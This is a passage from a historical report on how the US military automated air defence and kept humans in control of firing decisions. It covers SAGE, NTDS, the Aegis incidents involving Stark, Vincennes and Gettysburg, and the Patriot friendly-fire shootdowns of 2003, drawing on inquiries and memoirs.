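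The Army's objections are much better documented. The Air Force planned for SAGE to send firing instructions to the Army's Nike anti-aircraft missiles, but the Army was building its own computer, Missile Master, for the same job. In December 1955 Lieutenant General Stanley Mickelsen, who led the Army's Antiaircraft Command, protested that the plan affected his command's doctrine, organization and operations so much that the rest of the Army had to consider it. General Earle Partridge of the Air Force led both Air Defense Command and the joint headquarters to which Mickelsen's forces belonged. In May 1956 Partridge told the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, that "authority to control implies the right to specify the method". On this view, an officer with authority to decide whether a missile was fired could also decide which computer directed it.

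Wilson gave each side part of what it wanted. The Army kept Missile Master but had to modify it to accept instructions from SAGE. Normally SAGE would send firing instructions to Missile Master, where an Army commander could review them before the batteries carried them out. If SAGE failed or partly failed, Missile Master would direct the missiles itself. Engineers then had to connect two machines that sent data at different speeds, 1,300 bits a second for SAGE and 750 for Missile Master. Tests of the connection had only just begun in late 1959.

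In this case, two services agreed to a human check on a computer's firing instructions as part of a bargain, and doubts about the computer's judgment had little to do with it. The letters and briefings from 1955 and 1956 are good evidence of this, because the officers wrote them while they still hoped to win the dispute. Someone who saw only the finished system might easily mistake the check for a safety measure.

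By 1960 some of SAGE's own builders worried that the military's rush into computers would leave future leaders with only the options that the designers had foreseen. They led a study group of about 150 people, which shared this fear and recommended that someone oversee all the military's computer systems together. As Volmar observes, the group offered its own expertise for the job.

### Why hand plotting looked hopeless

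The Navy's problem began with the kamikaze attacks of 1944 and 1945, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships. The attacks sank or wrecked 71 Allied ships and killed more than 6,600 people, according to *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, a history of the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) by Boslaugh, a retired Navy captain. He was an assistant project officer on NTDS and wrote the book about half a century later.

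A fleet of that period divided the sky into wedges and gave each ship one to watch. Sailors with headsets listened to the radar reports and drew the tracks in grease pencil on a transparent screen, writing backwards so that officers on the other side could read them. Each ship read out its tracks by radio so that the others could copy them. The method worked reasonably well in the war, but with little margin. During one mass attack John Connally, later secretary of the Navy, was directing fighters for a whole task force and had to drop that job to guide a single pair of aircraft himself.

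Jet aircraft flew almost twice as fast. In exercises in 1948, the British navy found that its teams could handle about 12 simultaneous raids but were overwhelmed by more than 20, however skilled or numerous the plotters were. The US Navy held similar exercises in 1950. Its ships failed to record a quarter of the attackers and assigned a gun or a fighter to only about three-quarters of the rest, or 56 percent of the total. Even if every assigned weapon had destroyed its target, the other 44 percent would have reached the centre of the fleet unengaged.

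The case for automation appears in an official report as well as in the memories of people who later sold it. In *Case Study of the Development of the Naval Tactical Data System*, written for a National Academy of Sciences committee, Graf (1964) also concludes that large numbers of fast threats could overwhelm crews who relied on grease pencils and voice reports. Graf, too, relied on interviews with people from the Navy offices and companies that built the system, but recorded them within a few years of the events and checked progress reports and letters as well.

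The Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) put a digital computer on each ship. It kept the tracks, displayed them on consoles, exchanged them with other ships by radio data link and helped officers match weapons to targets.

### The captains' refusal

In 1962 some officers due to command new missile frigates came to the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) project office to complain. They told the staff that "no damned computer was going to tell them what to do", and that a computer would certainly not fire their nuclear-armed missiles. They said they would take their ships to sea but leave the system switched off. The project officers answered that NTDS was an aid to judgment and would never fire a weapon on its own. They believed, but did not say, that a captain who refused to use it would probably lose his command.

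Boslaugh belonged to that office, so he was close to the event, but he does not say who the captains were or how many came. He also names Connally and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's senior officer, as the leaders pressing for the system, and both men had left those posts by the end of 1961. The anecdote is good evidence that such objections existed, but it does little to establish how common they were.

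Theories of service identity would explain the refusal by how much command matters to a captain. Secrecy is another likely cause. The Navy hid the results of the 1950 exercises to keep them from the Soviet Union, so many American officers did not know of them either. Those officers had not seen the evidence that the old method was failing, so it would be unfair to accuse them of algorithm aversion.

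Other critics had practical objections. In May 1961 Commander Joseph Stoutenburgh of the project office flew to Hawaii to brief the staff of the Pacific Fleet, three of whose ships were in shipyards having the first NTDS equipment installed. Boslaugh reports in *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS* that reliability experts had told the staff that a system with so many parts could not run for more than a few minutes without a failure. Others had said that NTDS ships would be unable to work with ordinary ships, and that a computer breakdown would leave the crew unable to direct a battle at all. The staff feared that the ships would have to return to the yards to have the equipment removed.

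These were reasonable fears, because the Navy had already tried and abandoned several similar systems. Graf lists an unfinished semi-automatic system for controlling interceptors, a British display system that became unwieldy as engineers tried to make it handle more targets, and an American analogue system that was not accurate enough. The Navy also rejected a University of Illinois proposal to put the computers for a whole fleet on one "master ship", because the other ships could not have operated alone.

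Stoutenburgh answered the objections. The test equipment ashore had seldom failed, and technicians could usually repair it in about 15 minutes. Without the computer, the consoles would still work as ordinary radar screens. The ships would also keep their voice radios and plotting boards, which would let them work with older ships. When an officer asked whether he had any worries himself, he said that "your heavy combatants don't stand a chance against a massed Soviet air attack" and asked whether the officers meant to keep those ships in port until they got NTDS. Another officer then asked when the big ships would get it.

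This exchange comes from a letter Stoutenburgh wrote to Boslaugh in 1988, 27 years later, and he gives himself the best line. The objections are more believable than the sudden conversion, since he had no reason to invent criticism of his own system. The manual fallback was also less reassuring than it sounded, because after a breakdown a ship would have to rely on the same hand plotting that had let so many attackers through in 1950.

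About nine months after the briefing, the Navy ordered equipment for 17 ships. Graf dates the sea trials from October 1961 to April 1962, so the Navy's leaders committed themselves before the final results were in. Good test results may still have won over crews and staff officers.

### Moving the firing key

In the first NTDS ships, the computer passed targets to a separate weapons direction system, whose operators assigned them to launchers and fired the missiles. The designers had kept the two systems apart because NTDS was unproven. In early 1960, as their confidence grew, the project officers began to ask whether NTDS could absorb the weapons direction system.

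The software would have to calculate whether, when and where a missile could hit its target, work through the rules for an engagement, watch for unsafe conditions in the launchers and magazines, and assess the result of each shot. In May 1960 Stoutenburgh took the idea to the board that decided what equipment went into new ships. Two consoles, a control panel and a data converter would replace five consoles, six cabinets the size of refrigerators and an older converter. This would remove 7,000 pounds of equipment from high in the ship, free 300 cubic feet of space and eliminate two battle stations. It would also pass targets to the weapons a few seconds faster. The board agreed on condition that the new program fitted into the existing computers, whose memory was already nearly full.

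The Navy had created NTDS because it feared fast attackers. By Boslaugh's account, though, supporters persuaded the board to extend the system mostly by arguing that it would save weight, space and crew.

The firing key moved to the new control panel, where an officer would still select, load and fire the missiles, so in this report's terms a person stayed in the loop throughout. But responsibility for the surrounding machinery passed from the Bureau of Naval Weapons, which owned the old system, to the Bureau of Ships, which owned NTDS. Many at Naval Weapons were furious at losing work that had always been theirs. They also had a sound technical doubt about the memory. Some of their officers demanded a letter from Lieutenant Commander Joseph Randolph, who was in charge of the change, promising to resign his commission if he failed, and he sent it.

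The project gained a powerful sponsor in late 1962, when Rear Admiral Eli Reich took charge of all the Navy's ship-launched anti-aircraft missiles. Reich wanted to get a new search radar and Randolph's system to sea sooner. He asked what money and help the managers needed, then persuaded the Navy's leaders to install both in the frigate *Wainwright*, one ship earlier than planned.

The weapons program again ran short of memory when the Navy's programmers filled *Wainwright*'s two computers with other features, many for controlling fighters. Captain Robert Foreman, who was to command the ship, had run one of the missile programmes under Reich. He studied the software, ranked every function from essential to unnecessary, and told the programmers to delete from the bottom of the list until the weapons program fitted. His involvement was a change from two years earlier, when other prospective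 captains had threatened to leave the computer off. The Navy also sent two of *Wainwright*'s future crew to help test the software on land, which the project office called making users "part of the crime".

Senior officers did not need to understand the system to approve it. Boslaugh once asked a board of admirals to let him alter the missile switchboards on nine frigates so that the computer could run tests. After five minutes the chairman told him that nobody had understood a word. He then confirmed that Reich's office supported the change, remarked that Boslaugh and his colleague looked honest, and approved it. Boslaugh was in the room, and the story is more credible than most because it does not make him look especially clever. Reich's office had been harder to convince. Commander Wayne Meyer, who later led the development of Aegis, the successor to NTDS, had backed the change only after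 a trial at the test site measured radar errors in 15 minutes, a job that usually took hours.

*Wainwright* entered service in January 1966 and shot down six targets in missile trials that year. Randolph kept his commission.

If he had failed, there might be no memoir that mentions his pledge. Successful projects leave proud veterans who write to one another for decades, and Boslaugh's history depends heavily on their letters. A system can be remembered this way even if it did not work as intended. SAGE never had to stop a bomber, but its builders went on to run laboratories and companies, and one of those companies, MITRE, commissioned the history that most later accounts rely on. Opponents are less likely to leave such a record. Boslaugh mentions a veteran engineer at Naval Weapons who supposedly retired on hearing that the firing key would move, but he calls the story a legend and does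 not name the engineer.

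## Inquiries into Aegis and shipboard self-defence

Aegis, the US Navy's successor to NTDS, can fire on its own. NTDS could not, and in 1962 its project officers had told captains that a shipboard computer never would. The Navy developed Aegis in the 1970s because it expected Soviet aircraft and submarines to launch dozens of missiles at a carrier group at once, more than a crew could deal with one by one. It combines a radar, computers and missile launchers, and the first cruiser to carry it entered service in 1983. Much of the public evidence about how crews use such systems in combat comes from accident inquiries, whose investigators can compare what people remember with what the computers recorded.

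### Rules written in advance

A crew uses rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, to control how much Aegis does by itself. An officer writes them before the ship needs them, in the form "if a track meets these conditions, do this". One invented example covers any track that is below 300 feet, faster than 500 knots, heading for the ship and not responding to IFF. Once entered, a rule takes effect only when somebody activates it on the captain's authority, and they can switch it off again when the ship leaves a dangerous area.

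The mildest rules let the computer assign an identity to a track. Scharre describes two stronger settings in *Army of None* (2018). Under Auto SM, named after the Navy's Standard Missile, the system alerts the crew that a track meets the criteria and prepares the engagement, but a person must fire, which keeps that person "in the loop". Under Auto-Special, the system fires unless a person "on the loop" stops it. A captain could reserve Auto-Special for low, fast missiles and leave every other kind of track to the crew. A key-operated switch can also disable the launchers, whatever rules are in force.

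Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, imagines how this caution could endanger a ship. In the story, the destroyer *Nitze* is sailing near a Chinese-held reef with Aegis set to require an operator's permission. The alarm sounds less than five seconds before missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit the ship. Because the attack is fictional, it cannot show that an automatic setting would have saved anyone. But Montgomery, a Navy commander, also says that running Aegis with a person in the loop is standard procedure in peacetime. Kahn and colleagues call the Navy's approach a bias towards the human, in contrast to the Army's approach with Patriot.

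### USS Stark: a gun on standby

The frigate *Stark* did not have Aegis, and its last defence against a missile was a Phalanx gun. On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry, and a partly blacked-out copy of his report is available from the U.S. Navy (2018). *Stark* had anti-aircraft missiles, a 76-millimetre gun, machine guns, the Phalanx, and launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar. The crew used none of them. Sharp found that the Phalanx was on standby throughout the attack. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer in charge of the ship's combat information centre, had not switched it even to manual, and neither had the senior fire control technician. The sailor assigned to operate it had left for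 the toilet, with the technician's permission, about 19 minutes before the first missile hit, but nobody had told Moncrief.

The accounts differ on the gun's earlier state, but in none of them could it fire by itself. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* states that the crew placed it on standby at about 2108, a minute before the first hit. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at non-hostile low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

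This mattered because a Phalanx has very little time to work. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* reported that it could fire 3,000 rounds a minute at a missile within about a mile. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that mile in just over five seconds, long enough for about 270 rounds. A crew that wants to use the gun must therefore decide before the missile comes within range.

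*Stark*'s crew had time to decide on a response but did not see the need for one. They had the fighter on radar for at least eight minutes. When a radar operator asked to send it the standard warning, Moncrief told him to wait. At 2105 the fighter turned towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody in the combat information centre noticed. It fired its first missile at about 2107, while Brindel was in his cabin. Moncrief then sent an officer to the weapons control console, but the ship's second-in-command was sitting there and had to get up first.

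The rules of engagement gave a captain the right and the duty to defend the ship, and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack," so they did not cause the delay. A staff officer had warned the crew that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Moncrief and the others on watch had assumed that the fighter would fly past. That mistaken expectation and a habitual setting led people on the ship to keep the gun from firing automatically.

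Phalanx might have failed to prevent the 37 deaths even in automatic mode. It had intermittently failed one of its routine tests because of a badly connected wire. Brindel knew of the problem but had not formally reported it, because a replacement for the part his crew suspected was on order and an officer had told him the gun would still work in an emergency setting. The crew had not test-fired it for eight weeks, partly because they wrongly believed they needed an approved gunnery area. The missiles also approached 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire.

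Brindel had good reason to fear an automatic gun. In 1985 an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian 747 carrying pilgrims to Mecca. According to Time, Brindel said that every US naval commander in the Gulf had the incident drilled into them.

### USS Vincennes: seven minutes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. Iran accused the United States of doing it deliberately, but American investigators rejected the charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

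Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). His team had the tapes from the ship's radar and weapons computers, which the Navy's head analyst rated as good as any data the analysts had worked with. The flight recorded on the tapes differs from the crew's description of it.

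| Greenwich time | Recorded data | What people on the ship reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | An aircraft takes off 47 nautical miles away and answers IFF with the code its airport assigned | The ship begins to track it |
| 0650 | The aircraft is still sending the same code | An operator reads a military code and announces an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 0651 | The aircraft is 28 miles away and closing | The captain tells the task force commander that he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
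| 0652 | It climbs through 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire at 20 miles |
| 0653 | It is still climbing | A sailor reports that it is descending, and the captain decides to fire |
| 0654 | Two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | The captain has turned the firing key |

During these seven minutes the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired near its helicopter. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute for the decision itself.

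The false F-14 report probably began with a real signal. The operator's IFF equipment accepted replies only from a chosen distance. He had set that distance to the area of the airfield, and the setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals farther than normal, so he may have received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. American intelligence had linked the code he saw to Iranian F-14s.

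The report of a descent is harder to explain. The sailor who kept repeating it, and was shouting it by the end, had a console that would have shown the aircraft climbing. Three others on watch supported him, though perhaps not independently. Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening misperceive information that does not fit. The idea suits this case well, but it could explain almost any mistake that matched what a crew expected, so it needed testing. Crist recommended a programme to study stress aboard ships like *Vincennes*, and the Navy later ran experiments on the subject.

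The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners and military aircraft shared, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the holiday weekend. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle with American ships. One had ignored repeated warnings, and *Wainwright*, the ship on which the Navy had first moved the firing key to NTDS, had hit it with a missile.

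In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet Oman's air traffic control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July. Ships challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so their crews had little experience of a suspicious-looking airliner that did not reply. Fogarty found that the standard wording of the warnings did not clearly identify which aircraft a ship was calling. The pilots of Flight 655 may therefore not have realised that the warnings were meant for them.

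### Who or what misidentified the airliner

Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, and Rogers turned the key himself. The tapes rule out the common story that a computer mistook the airliner for a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

An automatic setting might or might not have spared the airliner, depending on its rules. A rule that used the altitude reading directly would not have mistakenly registered a descent, and a rule written for missiles just above the sea would not have applied to an aircraft at 13,500 feet. But a rule that classed any approaching aircraft as hostile if it did not respond would have caused the system to fire. The released inquiry has a heading for the ship's combat systems doctrine but no text under it, so the public does not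 know which rules the crew of *Vincennes* had entered.

Critics of the display have a stronger case than those who blame the computer's judgment. Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle mainly on four large screens, each 42 inches square, which could not show altitude in real time. To find it, someone had to look at a smaller console read-out. Rogers said he left these read-outs to operators better trained to use them. He was also watching the gunboats on his screen. After seeing a partial reconstruction of the engagement, Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and redesigning the displays to separate crucial information from the rest. The IFF setting could also mislead operators, because it stayed on the airfield when the aircraft moved.

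The official finding that the data were accurate is true of the computers, but it is little evidence of what Rogers could easily see. Investigators could not extract data from the display system, so they had no recording of what he did at his console.

The display is not a complete explanation either. Crist noted that the officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have seen that the aircraft was climbing with a quick look at the read-out directly in front of him. The officer testified that he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him. Rogers had also put this officer at his side and left a less experienced one in the post normally responsible for checking the reports. Crist added that Rogers commanded "by negation", meaning that subordinates act unless the captain objects. His position was rather like that of a person on the loop, except that he was supervising people instead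 of an automated system.

Kahn and colleagues use Aegis to illustrate the harm from a bias against automation. That bias explains the crew's neglect of the altitude data, but not the F-14 report, which came from trusting a brief IFF reading too much. Bode and Watts blame the operator's role. They argue that automation leaves people with minimal but impossibly complex tasks, and so unintentionally sets them up to fail. The shortage of time on *Vincennes* supports their argument, but the decisive check required only a glance at a number, and at least two people could have made it.

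The senior reviewers disagreed about which error mattered. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal and censured the officer who passed it on. Crowe doubted that any single report was decisive. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe advised withdrawing the censure, and the secretary of defense agreed. If Crowe was right, the better displays he recommended might not have saved Flight 655, because the danger came from a default label and rules that required captains not to wait for the first shot.

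### USS Gettysburg: friendly jets as cruise missiles

On 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Its crew had mistaken them for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking shipping and warships. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

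TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission* treated the mistake as puzzling because *Gettysburg* had a much more advanced Aegis than *Vincennes*, with better sensors and links to other units. A year later the Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh. It explains much of why the mistake happened, because this time the equipment was also giving the crew bad information.

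Ships and aircraft share their positions over a radio network called Link 16, which had been failing on *Gettysburg* for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. on the night of the accident. The ship's IFF equipment also had intermittent faults, and some replies appeared late or did not match the right track. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know IFF was not working. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

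The crew had wrong expectations as well. After the Houthis answered an American strike sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges. Later, people on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody had labelled the two jets "unknown". The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, which is close to a textbook case of automation bias.

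*Gettysburg* coordinated air defence for the whole carrier group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The ship's officers had not taken part in planning that night's strike. One official in the group told investigators that an earlier joint exercise had been too short to try something, see it fail and try something else.

The investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on Hodges and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us".

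The published accounts describe both launches as the captain's decision, and none suggests that Aegis fired by itself. They also complicate Scharre's argument that a person in the loop can stop the harm after one engagement, because *Gettysburg* had people in the loop and still fired at a second friendly aircraft about a minute after the first. A person can limit the damage only if they realise that the first shot was a mistake, and those who might have told Hodges were themselves confused.

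### What the Navy changed

After the attack on *Stark*, new rules of engagement made clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before responding. This lowered how sure a captain had to be that an aircraft was hostile before firing. The rules gave people more freedom to act but, as far as the public record shows, did not extend that freedom to machines. Most of Sharp's recommendations are blacked out, so they might include an instruction to use the Phalanx differently. On the day *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, the ship's one working Phalanx was in automatic with "hold fire" on, which presumably let the gun search for threats while a person controlled whether it fired.

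After *Vincennes*, the reviewers asked for clearer displays, a more formal procedure for designating targets near airliners and better discipline on the ship's internal voice circuits. They did not recommend changing how much of the decision Aegis made. The response to *Gettysburg* was similar. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had begun 15 training initiatives.

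In all three cases, the known remedies changed the rules, the information or the training, and left the decision to fire with the captain. A service that learns from accidents would probably have chosen such remedies, because investigators did not find that a machine had fired wrongly in any of the three, but so would a service whose captains guard their authority. Telling these explanations apart would require an accident in which Aegis had fired by itself.

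### How far an inquiry can be trusted

Inquiries are best at establishing a sequence of events. Four sailors agreed that the aircraft was descending, and without the tapes from *Vincennes* their account would probably have been accepted. But even good recordings cover only one side of an encounter. Fogarty asked for the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage, which only Iran could supply, and did not have them when he reported.

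Inquiries are much weaker evidence of how dangerous a practice is, because investigators seldom study the occasions when it does no harm. If officers accepted spoken reports without checking them in nine engagements out of ten, investigators would find this habit in about nine accidents out of ten, even if it had no effect on safety. The figure of 150 challenges in a month helps because it gives some idea of how often ships faced a similar situation. Near misses would help too, but the public heard of the 1985 one from Brindel when he was defending his own record.

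Inquiries also tend to concentrate on individuals. The Navy holds a captain responsible for whatever the ship does, so investigators look for something the captain could have done differently. Investigators work within the chain of command. Crist appointed both Sharp and Fogarty and was the first to review their findings. The Navy's senior officer, Admiral Carlisle Trost, approved of the *Stark* inquiry's focus on the ship and left questions about the command structure above it to a separate study. Brindel, whom the Navy forced to retire at a lower rank, complained that the investigation "didn't go high enough", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted*.

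The *Gettysburg* investigation placed responsibility somewhat higher in the chain of command. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk in the carrier group. But the Navy concealed the names of those it held responsible and any punishments. Hodges left the ship in January 2025, but The Washington Times (2025) notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour, so his departure may not have been a punishment.

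A captain who compared the first two cases could reasonably have concluded that firing was safer for his career than waiting. Brindel lost his command and rank after he did not fire. Rogers fired and killed 290 civilians, and Crowe wrote that he had done what his nation expected. Hodges, however, was criticized for firing. The difference may reflect whose people and aircraft the Navy had put at risk, but Rogers also had less than a minute to decide, while the investigators thought *Gettysburg*'s crew had enough time.

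*Gettysburg* also targeted a third Super Hornet that night but did not fire. Knowing why the crew held back would be as useful as knowing why it fired at the other two.

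## Inquiries into Patriot

No computer fired by itself in any of the Navy accidents, but a US Army Patriot missile battery did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to the most detailed public account. The missile killed an American pilot. Eleven days earlier, Patriot had killed the two crew members of a British Tornado jet. The Army had at first told its crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode, but then came to depend on it. After the second shootdown, the Army lost the right to fire Patriot without the Air Force's permission.

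### An automatic mode from a nuclear defence

The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 as a weapon against aircraft. Its semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system before it, but automatic mode was a much bigger change. Hawley once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the logic for automatic mode had come from, and the engineer said it was adapted from Safeguard.

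Safeguard, the first American defence against ballistic missiles to enter service, operated only briefly in the 1970s. It was meant to stop the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and its computer ran the battle once someone gave permission to start. Friendly aircraft do not fly that high, and in such a war the firing rule set out earlier favours shooting at almost anything. Patriot had to work much lower, where airliners and friendly jets also fly, and mostly against weapons that would do far less damage.

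The borrowed mode was also nearly all-or-nothing. Hawley complains that it had few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence the computer's choices without taking over the whole job.

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until it entered service. Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. The studies suggested it should not be for aircraft, because the software was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous tracks. The Army therefore initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley says the system included the mode because Safeguard had made it available and because some Cold War attacks might have called for it. As with SAGE, engineers had a solution before anyone had settled on the problem. Only a written instruction kept the mode switched off, and the Army could withdraw that instruction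 much faster than it could redesign Patriot.

### Scuds make it normal

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles as well. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, a crude missile of this type, and Patriot crews switched to automatic because they did not have time to work through such an engagement themselves. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) report in *The Human Side of Automation* that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode in both Gulf wars, with operators on the loop, monitoring the system.

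The number of Scuds that Patriot stopped is disputed. The physicist Theodore Postol told Congress in 1992 that optical evidence indicated a high miss rate, and Hawley takes no position. The Army's belief that Patriot had succeeded mattered more to its later behaviour than the number of Scuds stopped. Hawley also heard of cases in which Patriot, in automatic mode, misidentified tracks and nearly hit friendly aircraft. These reports were easy to disregard because they were anecdotal and no aircraft was lost.

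Aircraft fly differently from ballistic missiles, so using automatic mode only for ballistic missiles can protect aircraft, but only when the computer classifies them correctly. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.) Software upgrades never fully fixed these errors, and the people who wrote training courses and procedures did not hear about them. Users went on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

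### The 1992 warning

In 1992 Hawley, then working on another air defence project, concluded that the Army was heading for trouble. He urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, without success, and wrote a paper summarising research on how people supervise machines. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. Its routine postings tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the battery control station and battalion command post. Patriot's developers had assumed that automation would reduce the need for training, so the cuts would have looked reasonable to anyone who shared that assumption.

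Hawley's 1992 paper was not published until 2005, and the published version discusses the 2003 war and cites research from the late 1990s, so it cannot establish what the original contained. Hawley recalls a warrant officer on the Army's investigating team telling him that the original had predicted everything that happened, but people often remember having predicted a disaster. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), written under an Army contract, is better evidence. It warned that operators who only monitor a computer may be slow to notice an abnormal situation, take too long to respond, and lose their basic skills. It named Patriot as a weapon whose operators had moved into this role. The Army therefore had this general warning in writing nine years before the shootdowns. But the same report accepted that air defence needed computer support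 and proposed more research, so reading it would not necessarily have led an officer to switch anything off.

The Army's specialists in human performance also missed the danger. When Hawley reviewed 20 years of their assessments, he found that many of the problems of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier tests. Reviewers usually dismissed them as isolated training matters to fix later, and most were never fixed. Hawley was one of these specialists and includes himself in the criticism, which makes it more believable.

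### The Tornado

Patriot's task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, two British Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer, and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

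The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, traces the error to decisions made long before that night. Programmers had based the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile on the many types worldwide, which made it very broad. The inquiry thought they should have based it on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The planners of the routes home had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were.

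The Tornado's IFF had passed its ground check but had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could query the encrypted code but not the simpler unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although an unencrypted query would also have failed if the power loss had disabled the whole IFF set.

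The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, which in air defence can mean that a battery is cut off from its headquarters. The term does not imply that the weapon was in automatic mode.

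The crew followed their rules of engagement. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. They had the formal authority to hold fire, but almost everything they knew about the aircraft came from the computer that had misclassified it.

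### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. In automatic mode, a battery can fire only if the computer has classified a track as a target and a launcher is ready. With the launchers on standby, the computer could still choose targets, but no missile would launch until somebody changed the launchers' status.

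On 2 April the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Hawley's account, the Army later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who ran engagements from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare the launchers. But he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

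The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own seeker on the final approach. The seeker found no ballistic missile but detected an F/A-18, which Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, was flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have prepared the launchers. The commanders' safeguard had turned that order into an order to fire, the kind of interaction that Perrow's theory of normal accidents describes. The second look also failed, because the director gave the order before anyone had used the delay to check the track against another source.

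An Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the director for not aborting the missile in flight, because it believed the director had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought this was unfair and an example of hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew was certain, even after the launch, that they had fired at an F/A-18.

### Where the accounts disagree

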